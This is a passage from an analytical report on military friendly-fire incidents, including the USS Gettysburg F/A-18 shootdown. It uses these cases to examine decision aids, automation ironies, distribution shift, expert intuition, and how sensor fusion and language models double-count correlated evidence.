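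Eyer also described a safeguard that automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and stops the crew from firing at a contact that gives a valid reply. This lock protects a friendly aircraft only if the reply gets through. Engineers could instead block all firing while the ship's IFF is faulty, but then the ship could not defend itself against a real cruise missile. A clear warning that the IFF is unreliable avoids both problems, because the crew can still fire but knows to look for other evidence first.

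The Navy's public statements leave unclear how much these faults contributed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) named three contributing causes, none of them technical: too little training with the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF malfunction. Yet senior officers told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies, and that the IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers. That spending suggests the Navy considered the faults relevant. The faults also occurred on an upgraded ship. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* described Gettysburg as the first of its class to complete a deep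 modernisation, which included its air defence equipment.

### Months apart and a long night

Gettysburg was the strike group's air defence commander, responsible for protecting all of its ships, but it had spent little time with them. Gettysburg and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the incident. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. One member of the strike group told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

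The cruiser also took no part in planning the strikes. The air wing sent its air defence plan to only some of the units involved, without full approval from the air and missile defence commander. Investigators found that members of the CIC team did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. This is probably one reason the crew could believe that all the jets were back. A crew expecting two more aircraft from a certain direction could readily take two unknown contacts there to be friendly, but Gettysburg's crew had just been fighting off missiles and did not expect any more jets.

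Fatigue is harder to assess. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch's ability to understand what was happening. Business Insider also reported that crew fatigue may have played a role. The ship fired in the early morning local time, more than six hours after the strikes began. But the watch was also changing at about that time. Relieving tired people is the usual remedy for fatigue, but the replacements, who may have been fresher, did not know about the faulty IFF. A ship that changes its watch during an attack needs a reliable way to pass on what the previous watch has learned.

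Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and insisting if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Eyer's sources told him that someone on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to take notice. They also told him that an operator on Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that the report then got stuck in the computer system, which would mean it never reached the captain.

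Eyer explains that the admiral's staff supervise by "command by negation", in which a ship acts on its own judgement unless they object. This saves time in an attack, but silence counts as consent, so when the battle watch captain gave no order for five minutes, Gettysburg was free to keep firing. Like the veto in Patriot's automatic mode, this kind of supervision helps only if someone can tell in time that something is wrong.

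### How investigators divided the blame

Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They added that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. He had low situation awareness, and his CIC team was unable to help him regain it.

Whether the decision was unreasonable depends largely on what counts as "available to him". Investigators held that Hodges could have understood and mitigated both the poor state of his equipment and the weaknesses of his watch. His sailors had seen the IFF fail often enough for him to find out about it. If Eyer is right about the undisclosed software faults, though, Hodges could not have known why it was failing or which messages were missing. Calling the decision unreasonable is easier to justify by what he should have found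 out beforehand than by what he knew at 11:25.

According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs or not voicing concerns, and for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. He had about a minute to do so after the first shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in his endorsement that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency.

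Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, but Eyer wrote that Hodges had changed command without being fired. The Navy has refused to say whom it disciplined.

Gettysburg's crew relied too much on automation in a different way from the Patriot crew, who accepted their software's label for the Tornado. Gettysburg's system left the jets as unknown, and in Eyer's account an operator then labelled one of them an incoming missile. The crew had what the investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, so they took the lack of a friendly marker as a sign of an enemy.

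Time pressure may not excuse the mistake either. On the day of the shootdown, Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide, but the investigators concluded that there had been enough time to prevent this one. They had the benefit of hindsight, and a crew that believes a cruise missile is approaching will not feel it has time for another check. But many of the useful checks could have been made in the hours before the shots. Someone could have told the new watch about the IFF, sent Gettysburg the plan for the jets' return or confirmed which aircraft were still in the air.

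### What a better aid could have prevented

A decision aid could have helped with some of these causes, but in other cases it would have received the same bad data as the crew.

| Cause | What an aid could have done | What limits the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| New watch unaware of the IFF fault | Show a warning and the age of the last reply beside each track | Works only for faults the software can detect |
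| Crew believed all jets had landed | Keep a running count of aircraft still in the air | Needs up-to-date launch and landing data from the carrier |
| Reduced radar coverage during the helicopter landing | Flag contacts that appear where coverage has just returned, and compare them with earlier tracks | Cannot recover what the radar did not measure |
| Calls to cease fire not heard | Sound an alarm at the firing console | Someone must send the order, over a link that works |
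| IFF and Link 16 data missing or not matched to tracks | Compare the track with evidence from other sensors | An aid that uses the same data has the same gap |
| Little training together, and fatigue | Give the new watch a list of known faults and expected flights | Does not replace practice or sleep |

The IFF warning looks like the best of these. It requires no artificial intelligence and no judgement about whether a contact is hostile. The display would only have to show that its IFF data was old or incomplete, which would have given the crew a reason to try the radio before firing. The warning might not have caught every fault, because software can easily detect that a reply is two minutes old but may not detect that an expected message never arrived.

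An aid that recommended whether to fire might have made things worse. If it had worked from the ship's combined tracks, it would have had no friendly reply or Link 16 position for the jets, so it could easily have rated them as threats. The crew might then have treated that rating as independent confirmation, although it came from the same faulty network. A useful check would have needed evidence that did not pass through that network. The ship's own radar could have shown, for example, whether a contact was slowing down as a jet does before landing, but the helicopter landing had reduced the radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar emissions that Eyer's sources described would have been another independent clue.

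Other causes were decisions that no console could fix. The Navy deployed the group after it had trained together for two days, and sent the group's air defence commander elsewhere for weeks. Better software might have reduced the harm from those decisions. The Navy both corrected the Aegis software and started 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

According to official accounts, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters on 1 March 2026 during Iranian missile and drone attacks, and all six crew members survived and were soon recovered. A press report on a preliminary inquiry attributed the losses to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. That attribution is much less certain, because preliminary findings often change as investigators recover recordings and compare witnesses' accounts.

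The kind of aid that might have helped depends on who fired. The crew of a ground battery sees a track on a screen and can ask its headquarters about it. A fighter pilot has to fly the aircraft while working the radar and radio, but may get close enough to see the other aircraft. Iran does not fly F-15s, so a pilot who recognised the type would have had strong evidence that it was not Iranian. If the preliminary account is right, investigators would need to establish whether the pilot could see the jets, what replies his IFF received and what controllers had told him to expect, because the facts of the loss do not show which of these checks failed.

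Three losses in one incident also suggest that a single mistaken belief may have led to several shots. On Gettysburg, the belief that all the jets had landed led the crew to fire two missiles and target a third aircraft within minutes. A crew that has misunderstood the situation will tend to repeat its error with each new contact until someone corrects it. This makes it especially important to stop firing at the first sign of a mistake, and to have a way of doing so that does not depend on one person being heard on a busy voice circuit.

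### Identification between allies

Gettysburg and the jets it fired on belonged to the same navy and the same strike group. Between allies, different armed forces maintain the equipment at each end of an IFF query, and the Tornado was lost in 2003 after failures at both ends. For an American jet to appear as friendly on an ally's screen, its transponder must work and hold the right code, the ally's interrogator must work and hold the matching code, and the ally's system must attach the reply to the right track. If each of the five conditions holds 98% of the time, independently of the others, about one jet in ten will not appear as friendly.

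Allies also need to know each other's plans, which is difficult when those plans change within hours. Software could pass codes, routes and return times between forces automatically, but only if each government agrees to share them. Some will keep details of their strikes secret, and an aid given only part of the flying programme might treat an undeclared friendly aircraft as suspicious.

Luck has sometimes kept these gaps from causing losses. According to Business Insider, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in February 2024, and they failed to reach it only because the ship's radar system malfunctioned.

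Stopping a mistaken engagement is also harder between allies. An American admiral had clear authority to order Gettysburg to hold fire, but nobody on his staff gave the order in time. An American commander who sees an ally firing on American jets may lack that authority and have to go through a liaison officer or another country's headquarters. Unless the two forces have agreed in advance who can order a ceasefire and on which circuit, the missile may hit before the warning arrives.

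## Theory: environments that cannot be specified in advance

Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile also matched a Tornado descending to land. Once investigators found that fault, engineers could narrow the criteria. It is less clear whether anyone could have written rules beforehand for every case a crew might meet, and whether people or machines do better in the cases the rules leave out.

### What a full specification requires

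To specify an environment, a designer lists the situations that can arise, the correct response to each, and the signs that distinguish them. Any two situations that call for different responses must differ in at least one sign that the sensors can measure. If an airliner and a bomber fly at the same height and speed and send the same code, the software cannot distinguish them, so it cannot reliably select the right response even if the designer has listed one for each.

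An environment is non-specifiable when nobody can list all the relevant situations and correct responses before they occur, even with broad rules. Having many possible situations does not necessarily make an environment non-specifiable. The 18 cues available to the naval crews that Liebhaber and Feher studied would give 262,144 combinations even if each cue had only two values, but one rule can cover thousands of combinations, like the Aegis rule that labelled very high, very fast aircraft "assumed enemy".

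War can produce events that nobody anticipated. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an incoming ballistic missile after detecting light reflected off clouds. James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, recounts how a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, overrode the system. Its designers had evidently not planned for a reflection that looked like a missile launch.

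Sometimes nobody can state the goal until the circumstances are known. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, gives the example of Germany in 1914, when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia but not France. His generals said no, because changing the intricate mobilisation plans would throw the army into chaos. The article suggests that an AI might rework such plans quickly enough to offer a leader that option. Even so, the planners could not have told an AI years earlier which war the Kaiser would want.

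The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in automating triage. According to Johnson, a NATO command and Johns Hopkins University were developing a digital assistant to decide which casualties to treat first. Its developers can train it on injury data, but they would also have to decide in advance how to rank a badly wounded civilian against a less badly wounded soldier. A commander might rank them differently after an airport bombing than in the middle of a battle.

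An opponent can also study the list and change behaviour to defeat it. In 2009, Johnson writes, Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software to break into unsecured video feeds from American Predator drones. Anyone watching could see where the drone was looking and stay out of its view. Air defence rules have the same weakness. Suppose that 900 of 950 harmless aircraft send a civilian code and one of 50 attackers does. A rule that passes every aircraft with a civilian code misses one attacker. If the attackers learn of the rule and 40 of them send the code, it misses 40. The code is then much weaker evidence that an aircraft is harmless, although the software works as before.

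### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Even a complete list may not be enough if the crew has too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), called this principle the law of requisite variety. He discussed it in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted 1991). Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, gives the formula:

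V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, measured here as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct possibilities. D is the set of disturbances, R is the set of responses, and E is the set of outcomes that remain after the response. K is buffering, anything that absorbs disturbances without a choice of response, as armour does.

With 64 kinds of disturbance and 16 responses, V(D) is 6 and V(R) is 4. Without buffering, V(E) is at least 2, which means at least four different outcomes. This assumes that the controller makes one response to each disturbance, and that different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes. At least one response has to be used for four or more disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome. If only one outcome is acceptable, at most 16 of the 64 disturbances can end in it, however well the controller recognises them.

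The second assumption often fails in air defence. Holding fire is the right response to an airliner, a friendly jet with a broken transponder and a medical helicopter, and all three then fly on safely. A crew with only a few responses may therefore cope with many situations. Principia Cybernetica Web makes a similar point about a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movements. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law a limited tautology that may cause designers to miss options, though he accepts that it offers one useful strategy among others.

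A navy therefore cannot use the law to work out how many weapons or procedures a ship needs. A related version, more useful for decision aids, is that a controller can respond differently to two situations only if it can represent them as different. Giving a Patriot crew more ways to shoot would not have saved the Tornado, because the software classified the jet as a missile. An aid that distinguished the two would have helped even if the crew could only fire or hold fire.

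The formula also assumes the 64 disturbances are known, so it doesn't cover a 65th that nobody has thought of. Principia Cybernetica Web advises keeping as much internal variety as possible, since the possible disturbances are unlimited. One way to do that is to keep a person in the system who can improvise, though whether this works depends on how the automation has changed that person's job.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

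*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation can add to the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The designer leaves operators the tasks that he or she could not work out how to automate, and often gives little thought to supporting them.

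Operators also get less practice. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. This fits what Hawley found in Patriot units, where crews supervised a system whose work they had rarely done themselves.

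An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who has to act at once can use only minimal information. Operators cannot avoid this problem by watching closely until something goes wrong. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

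Checking the software's decisions is harder still. If designers use a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, an operator cannot check each decision in real time. If they slow it down so that the operator can follow its reasoning, they lose some of the benefit. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the aid added to their work.

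Automation may still reduce the total number of errors, even if it makes crews worse at hard cases. Suppose a crew judges 1,900 routine tracks and 100 hard ones, and gets 2% of the routine tracks and 20% of the hard ones wrong, for a total of 58 errors. Software then takes over the routine tracks with a 1% error rate, while the crew, now out of practice, gets 30% of the hard ones wrong. The total falls to 49, but errors on hard tracks rise from 20 to 30. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of the hard tracks are airliners or incoming missiles.

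Some of Bainbridge's remedies suit the military. Operators could work by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, which Gettysburg's IFF did not. For failures that develop within seconds, she advises relying on an automatic response or, if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, not building the plant. A ship's captain does not have that last option, because he cannot choose whether to be attacked.

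Training also has a limit, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, since their operators so rarely have to step in. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to training, procedures and design. These are the usual remedies for human error, but they can also make a problem worse. For instance, a procedure written after one accident may teach crews to look for that accident and miss a different one.

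### Can learned models do without the list?

Bainbridge was writing about software that followed rules people had written. Wood and colleagues stress that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. A learned model does not need handwritten rules because it learns from examples, and it may generalise, which means it correctly handles cases that were not among those examples. A model trained on thousands of flight paths, for instance, might recognise a landing approach to an airfield that was not in its training data.

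People also fail in unfamiliar situations, as the Vincennes crew did when an airliner approached during their fight with gunboats. Showing that a machine makes mistakes in new situations therefore doesn't show that people would do better. A fair test gives people, machines and the two together the same unfamiliar cases and compares their errors.

Older evidence shows that simple formulas can beat experts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1954 review of about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with statistical ones. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case. In a later study, a researcher built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians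 they copied, because they applied the same judgement consistently. These studies show that machines can be more consistent than people, but they tested formulas on new patients of a familiar kind, so they don't show that machines can cope with an event nobody foresaw.

### Distribution shift

The main difficulty for learned models is distribution shift, which occurs when the conditions of use differ from the training data. A model's measured accuracy is an average over the mix of cases tested. Suppose a model errs on 2% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Its error rate is 2.4% in a test where 1% of the cases are unfamiliar, but 13.4% in a war where 30% are. The same signs can also come to indicate different situations, as when attackers start copying a civilian code, and then the model becomes unreliable even on cases that look familiar.

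How well a particular model copes with unforeseen conditions is an empirical question. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) ask whether a system's performance declines gradually at or just beyond the edge of its design domain, the range of conditions it was built for. Some methods store what they learn in a lookup table and cannot respond to inputs missing from it. For larger neural networks, Larwood and colleagues consider it an open problem how much good performance comes from memorising examples and how much from generalising beyond them.

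Their worked example is an imaginary AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. An aircraft's request for an unplanned landing takes the system to the edge of its design domain, and it makes a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. The controller may accept it anyway. If this keeps happening, the controller may start ignoring the system altogether, even when it is right, which can cause errors in familiar cases too.

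Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the system nears the edge of its domain, or a safety margin around the expected conditions. They acknowledge that software may have trouble detecting the edge, and that checking whether a domain has the right boundaries is an unsolved research problem. Such a warning would help a crew, but if it rarely fails, the crew may come to treat its absence as proof that nothing is wrong.

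Testing has a statistical limit as well. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a single error. Those trials must also resemble the conditions of use, which armed forces struggle to achieve. Danzig told Breaking Defense that developers of self-driving cars can test them on public roads, whereas military tests cannot really reproduce what an enemy will do. Simulations can supply more trials, but someone has to decide what goes into them. Testers can withhold a whole class of aircraft from the training data and see how the model handles it, or have a separate team invent attacks. Both are good tests of generalisation, but they only cover surprises that a tester has thought of.

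All of this applies to people too. Patriot crews trained on generic threats and then met a friendly jet with a failed transponder, which is a human example of distribution shift. The difficulty of testing for unlisted cases is as much a reason to distrust a crew's exercise results as a machine's high score, and it does not show whether the crew or the machine would do better. The US Air Force's trials of AI planners in 2025 and 2026 give some direct evidence on unfamiliar problems.

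### When intuition deserves trust

If nobody can test every case, it helps to know when people are likely to develop good judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what is happening, and people must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

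An experienced fire commander usually meets both conditions. Buildings give signs before they collapse, and the commander sees many fires and how they end. Klein found that these commanders typically thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. This is fast enough for an emergency, but the first idea has to be good. When a skyscraper burns with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, the commander has had no chance to learn the relevant cues.

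An air defence crew can learn what ordinary air traffic looks like because it sees thousands of aircraft pass without incident, but it sees very few real attacks. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the crew's intuition that a flight looks normal therefore deserves more trust than its intuition that an aircraft is about to attack. Kahneman and Klein expect expertise to be uneven in this way in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud.

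Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein cite an early 20th-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and felt their tongues to check. He did not wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true. A force that records everyone it kills as hostile would have a similar problem, because its records would confirm every decision to fire.

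Machines also need regular cues. If nothing the sensors measure distinguishes an attacker from an airliner, a machine cannot tell them apart. But the studies of clinicians suggest that a machine may be able to use cues too weak or too numerous for a person to combine consistently. It might therefore perform well in some environments where human intuition does not develop.

A machine also needs the opportunity to learn. Developers can pool recordings from a whole fleet and add simulated cases, giving a model more examples than any operator could see in a career. But a model may need more examples than a person does, and real attacks are rare. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. More data does not correct bad feedback either. If a force counts all its victims as hostile, a model trained on its records would learn the same error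 and apply it more consistently.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound. Kahneman and Klein write that people are too confident in a judgement when the evidence is flimsy but repetitive, because the pieces agree with one another. The Tornado's missing IFF reply had this effect because the software and the crew both relied on it.

They treat the ability to recognise when a situation is new as a mark of real expertise. This may be the best argument for keeping an expert in the system, since software may not detect that it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. But experience alone doesn't guarantee this ability. The naval crews in Liebhaber and Feher's review sometimes explained away odd readings. Comparisons of people and machines should therefore measure how often each detects an unfamiliar case, as well as how often each is correct.

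### Johnson's case for human orientation

Johnson argues that AI cannot effectively help people understand the strategic environment, let alone replace them. He bases this on the observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop, US Air Force officer John Boyd's description of how people make decisions. When people orient, they draw on their culture, experience and current circumstances to make sense of what they observe. Orientation also affects what they notice next.

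Johnson argues that war is an interaction with an opponent who reacts, so small events can have large effects and past cases are an unreliable guide to the next one. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases, while people can also infer the best explanation for something they have never encountered, reflect on their own thinking and change their aims. He concludes that the spread of AI makes human judgement more important at every level of command.

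The argument shows that war is hard to predict, but this unpredictability is a problem for people too. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which highly experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at making long-term political forecasts. Johnson admits that human decisions in these conditions are far from perfect, and offers no trial in which people and machines faced the same new situation. Petrov's case shows that a person can correct a machine, but on the Vincennes, the crew's orientation contributed to the error because they expected an attack.

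Johnson's conclusion also covers very different tasks. He limits himself to "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks such as facial recognition or navigation, and accepts that it can speed up logistics and the sorting of intelligence. A display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing can correct a crew's misunderstanding without any strategic reasoning. He also discusses nuclear crises, for which there is hardly any training data. Wood and colleagues' warning against treating military AI as one thing applies to this range of tasks, and also to newer general-purpose language models, which are not narrow in Johnson's sense. His theory is about older systems, so experiments are needed to find out whether these models can orient themselves in an unfamiliar situation.

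Johnson's argument about goals is stronger. Deciding how many soldiers' lives an objective is worth, or when a state should seek peace, takes values and authority as well as prediction. Even if a machine forecast every consequence correctly, someone with authority would still have to decide which consequences were acceptable. This supports human control over aims and limits, but it does not show that a person should identify each track.

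He also warns that a person's orientation may depend on the machine. Software that selects what a commander sees has already influenced the decision, especially if it does not disclose what it left out. Danzig objects to relying on a "human in the loop" for the same reason, since people who get all their data from a machine cannot independently check it. An operator's judgement can add something in a case the designers did not foresee only if some of the evidence reaches the operator by another route.

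## Theory: combining unreliable and conflicting sources

A second source of evidence helps an operator check a machine only if it is separate from the first, which is often hard to establish. Much of what a crew sees has already gone through data fusion. Cummings and colleagues describe how the software filters raw information and combines it into relevant groups before displaying it. The operator then sees the combined estimate, often without the reports behind it.

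### From separate reports to one track

When a report arrives, fusion software first matches it to an object. It predicts where each existing track should be by now from its last position, speed and heading. An aircraft at 480 knots covers two-thirds of a nautical mile in five seconds, so an echo about that far along its heading probably comes from the same aircraft. If no track fits, the software starts a new one. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (2026) lists false alarms, missed detections and a changing number of objects among the difficulties.

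The software then updates its estimate by averaging the prediction and the new report, usually weighting each by one over the square of its typical error. Suppose the prediction puts an aircraft 20.6 miles away with a typical error of 0.3 miles, and a radar report puts it at 20.0 miles with a typical error of 0.1 miles. The radar report gets 90% of the weight, so the new estimate is 20.06 miles. Its typical error is 0.095 miles, slightly smaller than the radar report's.

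This calculation assumes that the report belongs to that aircraft and that the two errors are unrelated. If the echo came from another aircraft nearby, the software would give a wrong position with more confidence than before, and could also transfer the track's identity to the wrong aircraft.

### How sources fail

| Fault | Example | Do more reports of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A radar's range readings vary at random | Yes, because random errors partly cancel out |
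| Staleness | A position or label was right when someone recorded it | Only if the new reports are more recent |
| Mislabelling | A database lists an airliner as a fighter | No, if every system uses that database |
| Jamming | Enemy transmissions drown out radar echoes | No, if they affect all the radars |
| Deception | An attacker sends a civilian code | No, and they may make the deception more convincing |
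| Common origin | Two ships pass on one radar's report | No, because the second report adds nothing |

Missing data can mislead as much as wrong data. Gettysburg's crew, for example, did not know that their data links had gaps. CSET also warns that sensor availability can skew data. A force with good sensors on only one side of its area may see most of its contacts there and wrongly conclude that the other side is quiet.

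How quickly information goes stale depends on what it describes. A fast aircraft's position is out of date within seconds, while the label on a building may stay correct for years and then become wrong without anyone noticing, as with the outdated record of a school in Minab during the 2026 Iran war.

Waiting for a second source can make the evidence older. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, calculates how old the evidence is when a rule requires several sensors to report before a decision. For n sensors that each report every P seconds with a delay of d seconds, the average age under a rule that requires k of them is:

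d + P × k/(n + 1)

If three sensors each report every 10 seconds with a 2-second delay, the evidence is on average 4.5 seconds old when the rule requires only one report and 9.5 seconds old when it requires all three. In 9.5 seconds, an aircraft flying at 480 knots moves more than a mile. In a port surveillance example with three unequal sensors, the slowest sensor made the evidence too old 45% of the time, and speeding up either of the other two would not have changed that.

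Monzon Baeza concludes that adding sensors makes automatic decisions older, but under the formula the effect depends on how many sensors must agree. If the rule requires two reports, going from three sensors to four lowers the average age from 7 seconds to 6. A navy can therefore add sensors without slowing its decisions, as long as it does not also require more of them to agree.

### What a second flag is worth

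Bayes' rule gives the chance that a contact is hostile once a report has come in. It uses the chance beforehand and how often such a report occurs for hostile and for friendly contacts. Suppose that 2% of contacts are hostile, and that a sensor flags 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of friendly ones. After one flag, the chance that a contact is hostile is:

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 28%

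Among 10,000 contacts, the sensor flags 190 of the 200 hostile ones and 490 of the 9,800 friendly ones, so most flagged contacts are friendly.

A second sensor with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. It flags about 180 of those 190 hostile contacts but only about 25 of the 490 friendly ones, so a contact with two flags is 88% likely to be hostile. If the second flag is a copy of the first, all 680 contacts have two flags and the chance that a contact is hostile stays at 28%.

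An aid that wrongly assumes independence would show 88% for all 680 contacts. A crew that fires on anything above 80% would then fire on 490 friendly aircraft instead of about 25. The extra errors come entirely from counting the sensor's evidence twice.

Many sources are partly dependent. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that two data streams may use the same map or starting assumption, or that one may already contain measurements from the other. The next table shows the effect of this dependence in the Bayes example if the two sensors' flags are equally correlated among hostile contacts and among friendly ones.

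| Correlation between the two sensors' flags | Chance that a contact with two flags is hostile |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 88% |
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 1 (copy) | 28% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the share of friendly aircraft among contacts with two flags, from 12% to 28%. Adding more sensors of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size: k reports with correlation ρ are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than two.

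An operator cannot detect double counting from a single confidence figure, because 88% looks the same whether or not the software calculated it correctly. The figure can also hide a conflict between sensors. In the example, if one sensor flags a contact and an independent one does not, the results cancel out and the chance returns to 2%. A contact that neither sensor has examined also has a 2% chance, but an operator might well want to look again at the one on which the sensors disagree.

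In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted strike, software combines a man's social media posts, phone contacts and movements into a risk score of seven out of ten, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. A single friendship could account for an online connection, several phone calls and a trip near a base. The story does not explain how the score treats such overlap, but if it counted these as three independent signs, it would be too high, and the analyst would have little time to notice the error.

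### When nobody knows how much sources overlap

Engineers have cautious methods for combining estimates when they do not know how the errors are related. One of these, covariance intersection, gives a result that stays valid however strongly the errors are correlated. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1, where variance measures the spread of the errors. If the errors were independent, combining the estimates would halve the variance to 0.5. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1, so the second estimate does not improve the stated precision.

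Assuming that sources are completely dependent guards against the false engagements that assuming independence can cause, but it risks missing threats when the sources really are independent. In the Bayes example, an aid that always counted two flags as one would give the 180 hostile contacts with two independent flags only a 28% probability of being hostile. A crew with an 80% threshold would not fire on any of them. Engineers can do better if they know part of the dependence, but *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods for partly known dependence as an active area of research and methods for wholly unknown correlation as mature.

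Language models have the same difficulty when they summarise several written reports. Shao and colleagues tested four models on artificial cases in which two sources each issued three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report was 65% reliable. They set how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other and told the models, so the right answer could be calculated exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if there was no dependence, and only one if dependence was complete.

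The researchers then told the models to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. A sensible rule can therefore help or hurt, depending on how dependent the reports are and how the model would have answered without the rule. The prompt also stated how dependent the reports were, which an intelligence officer rarely knows.

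*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) tested what happens when software wrongly assumes that its sources are independent. AI agents wrote reports on artificial documents, and a simple method combined the reports into an estimate with a margin of error. The resulting range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report on a document, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because the method treated each report as new evidence and made the range far too narrow. This overconfidence disappeared when the reports came from many separate documents.

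Searching for similar reports is an unreliable way to find copies. Two independent radars should agree closely if both are accurate, while two analysts can describe the same intercepted call in completely different words. Bara found that the number of groups a duplicate filter sorted reports into depended heavily on how the reports were presented, but barely changed when the number of original sources changed fourfold. Bara also proves that no method using only the reports can always distinguish copies from independent agreement.

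Each report therefore needs a record of its origin, but the record helps only if it is genuine and the software uses it properly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a message's claimed source changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing confirmed the claim. An enemy could exploit this by labelling false reports as coming from a trusted source. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested models on medical publications, warns that they can give too much weight to several papers on one clinical trial, even when they recognise that the papers share it.

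A 2019 experimental study by Enke and Zimmermann, cited by Bara, found that people also systematically overlook correlation and double count information from a common source. The problem would therefore remain without the software, and a crew under time pressure has even less opportunity to trace where each report came from.

### What fusion can and cannot add

Fusion software can apply the same weights to thousands of reports, which no crew could do by hand. It can also keep the age and origin of every report, so an aid could show "two flags, one radar, 40 seconds old" beside its estimate. This would give an operator a reason to look for another source.

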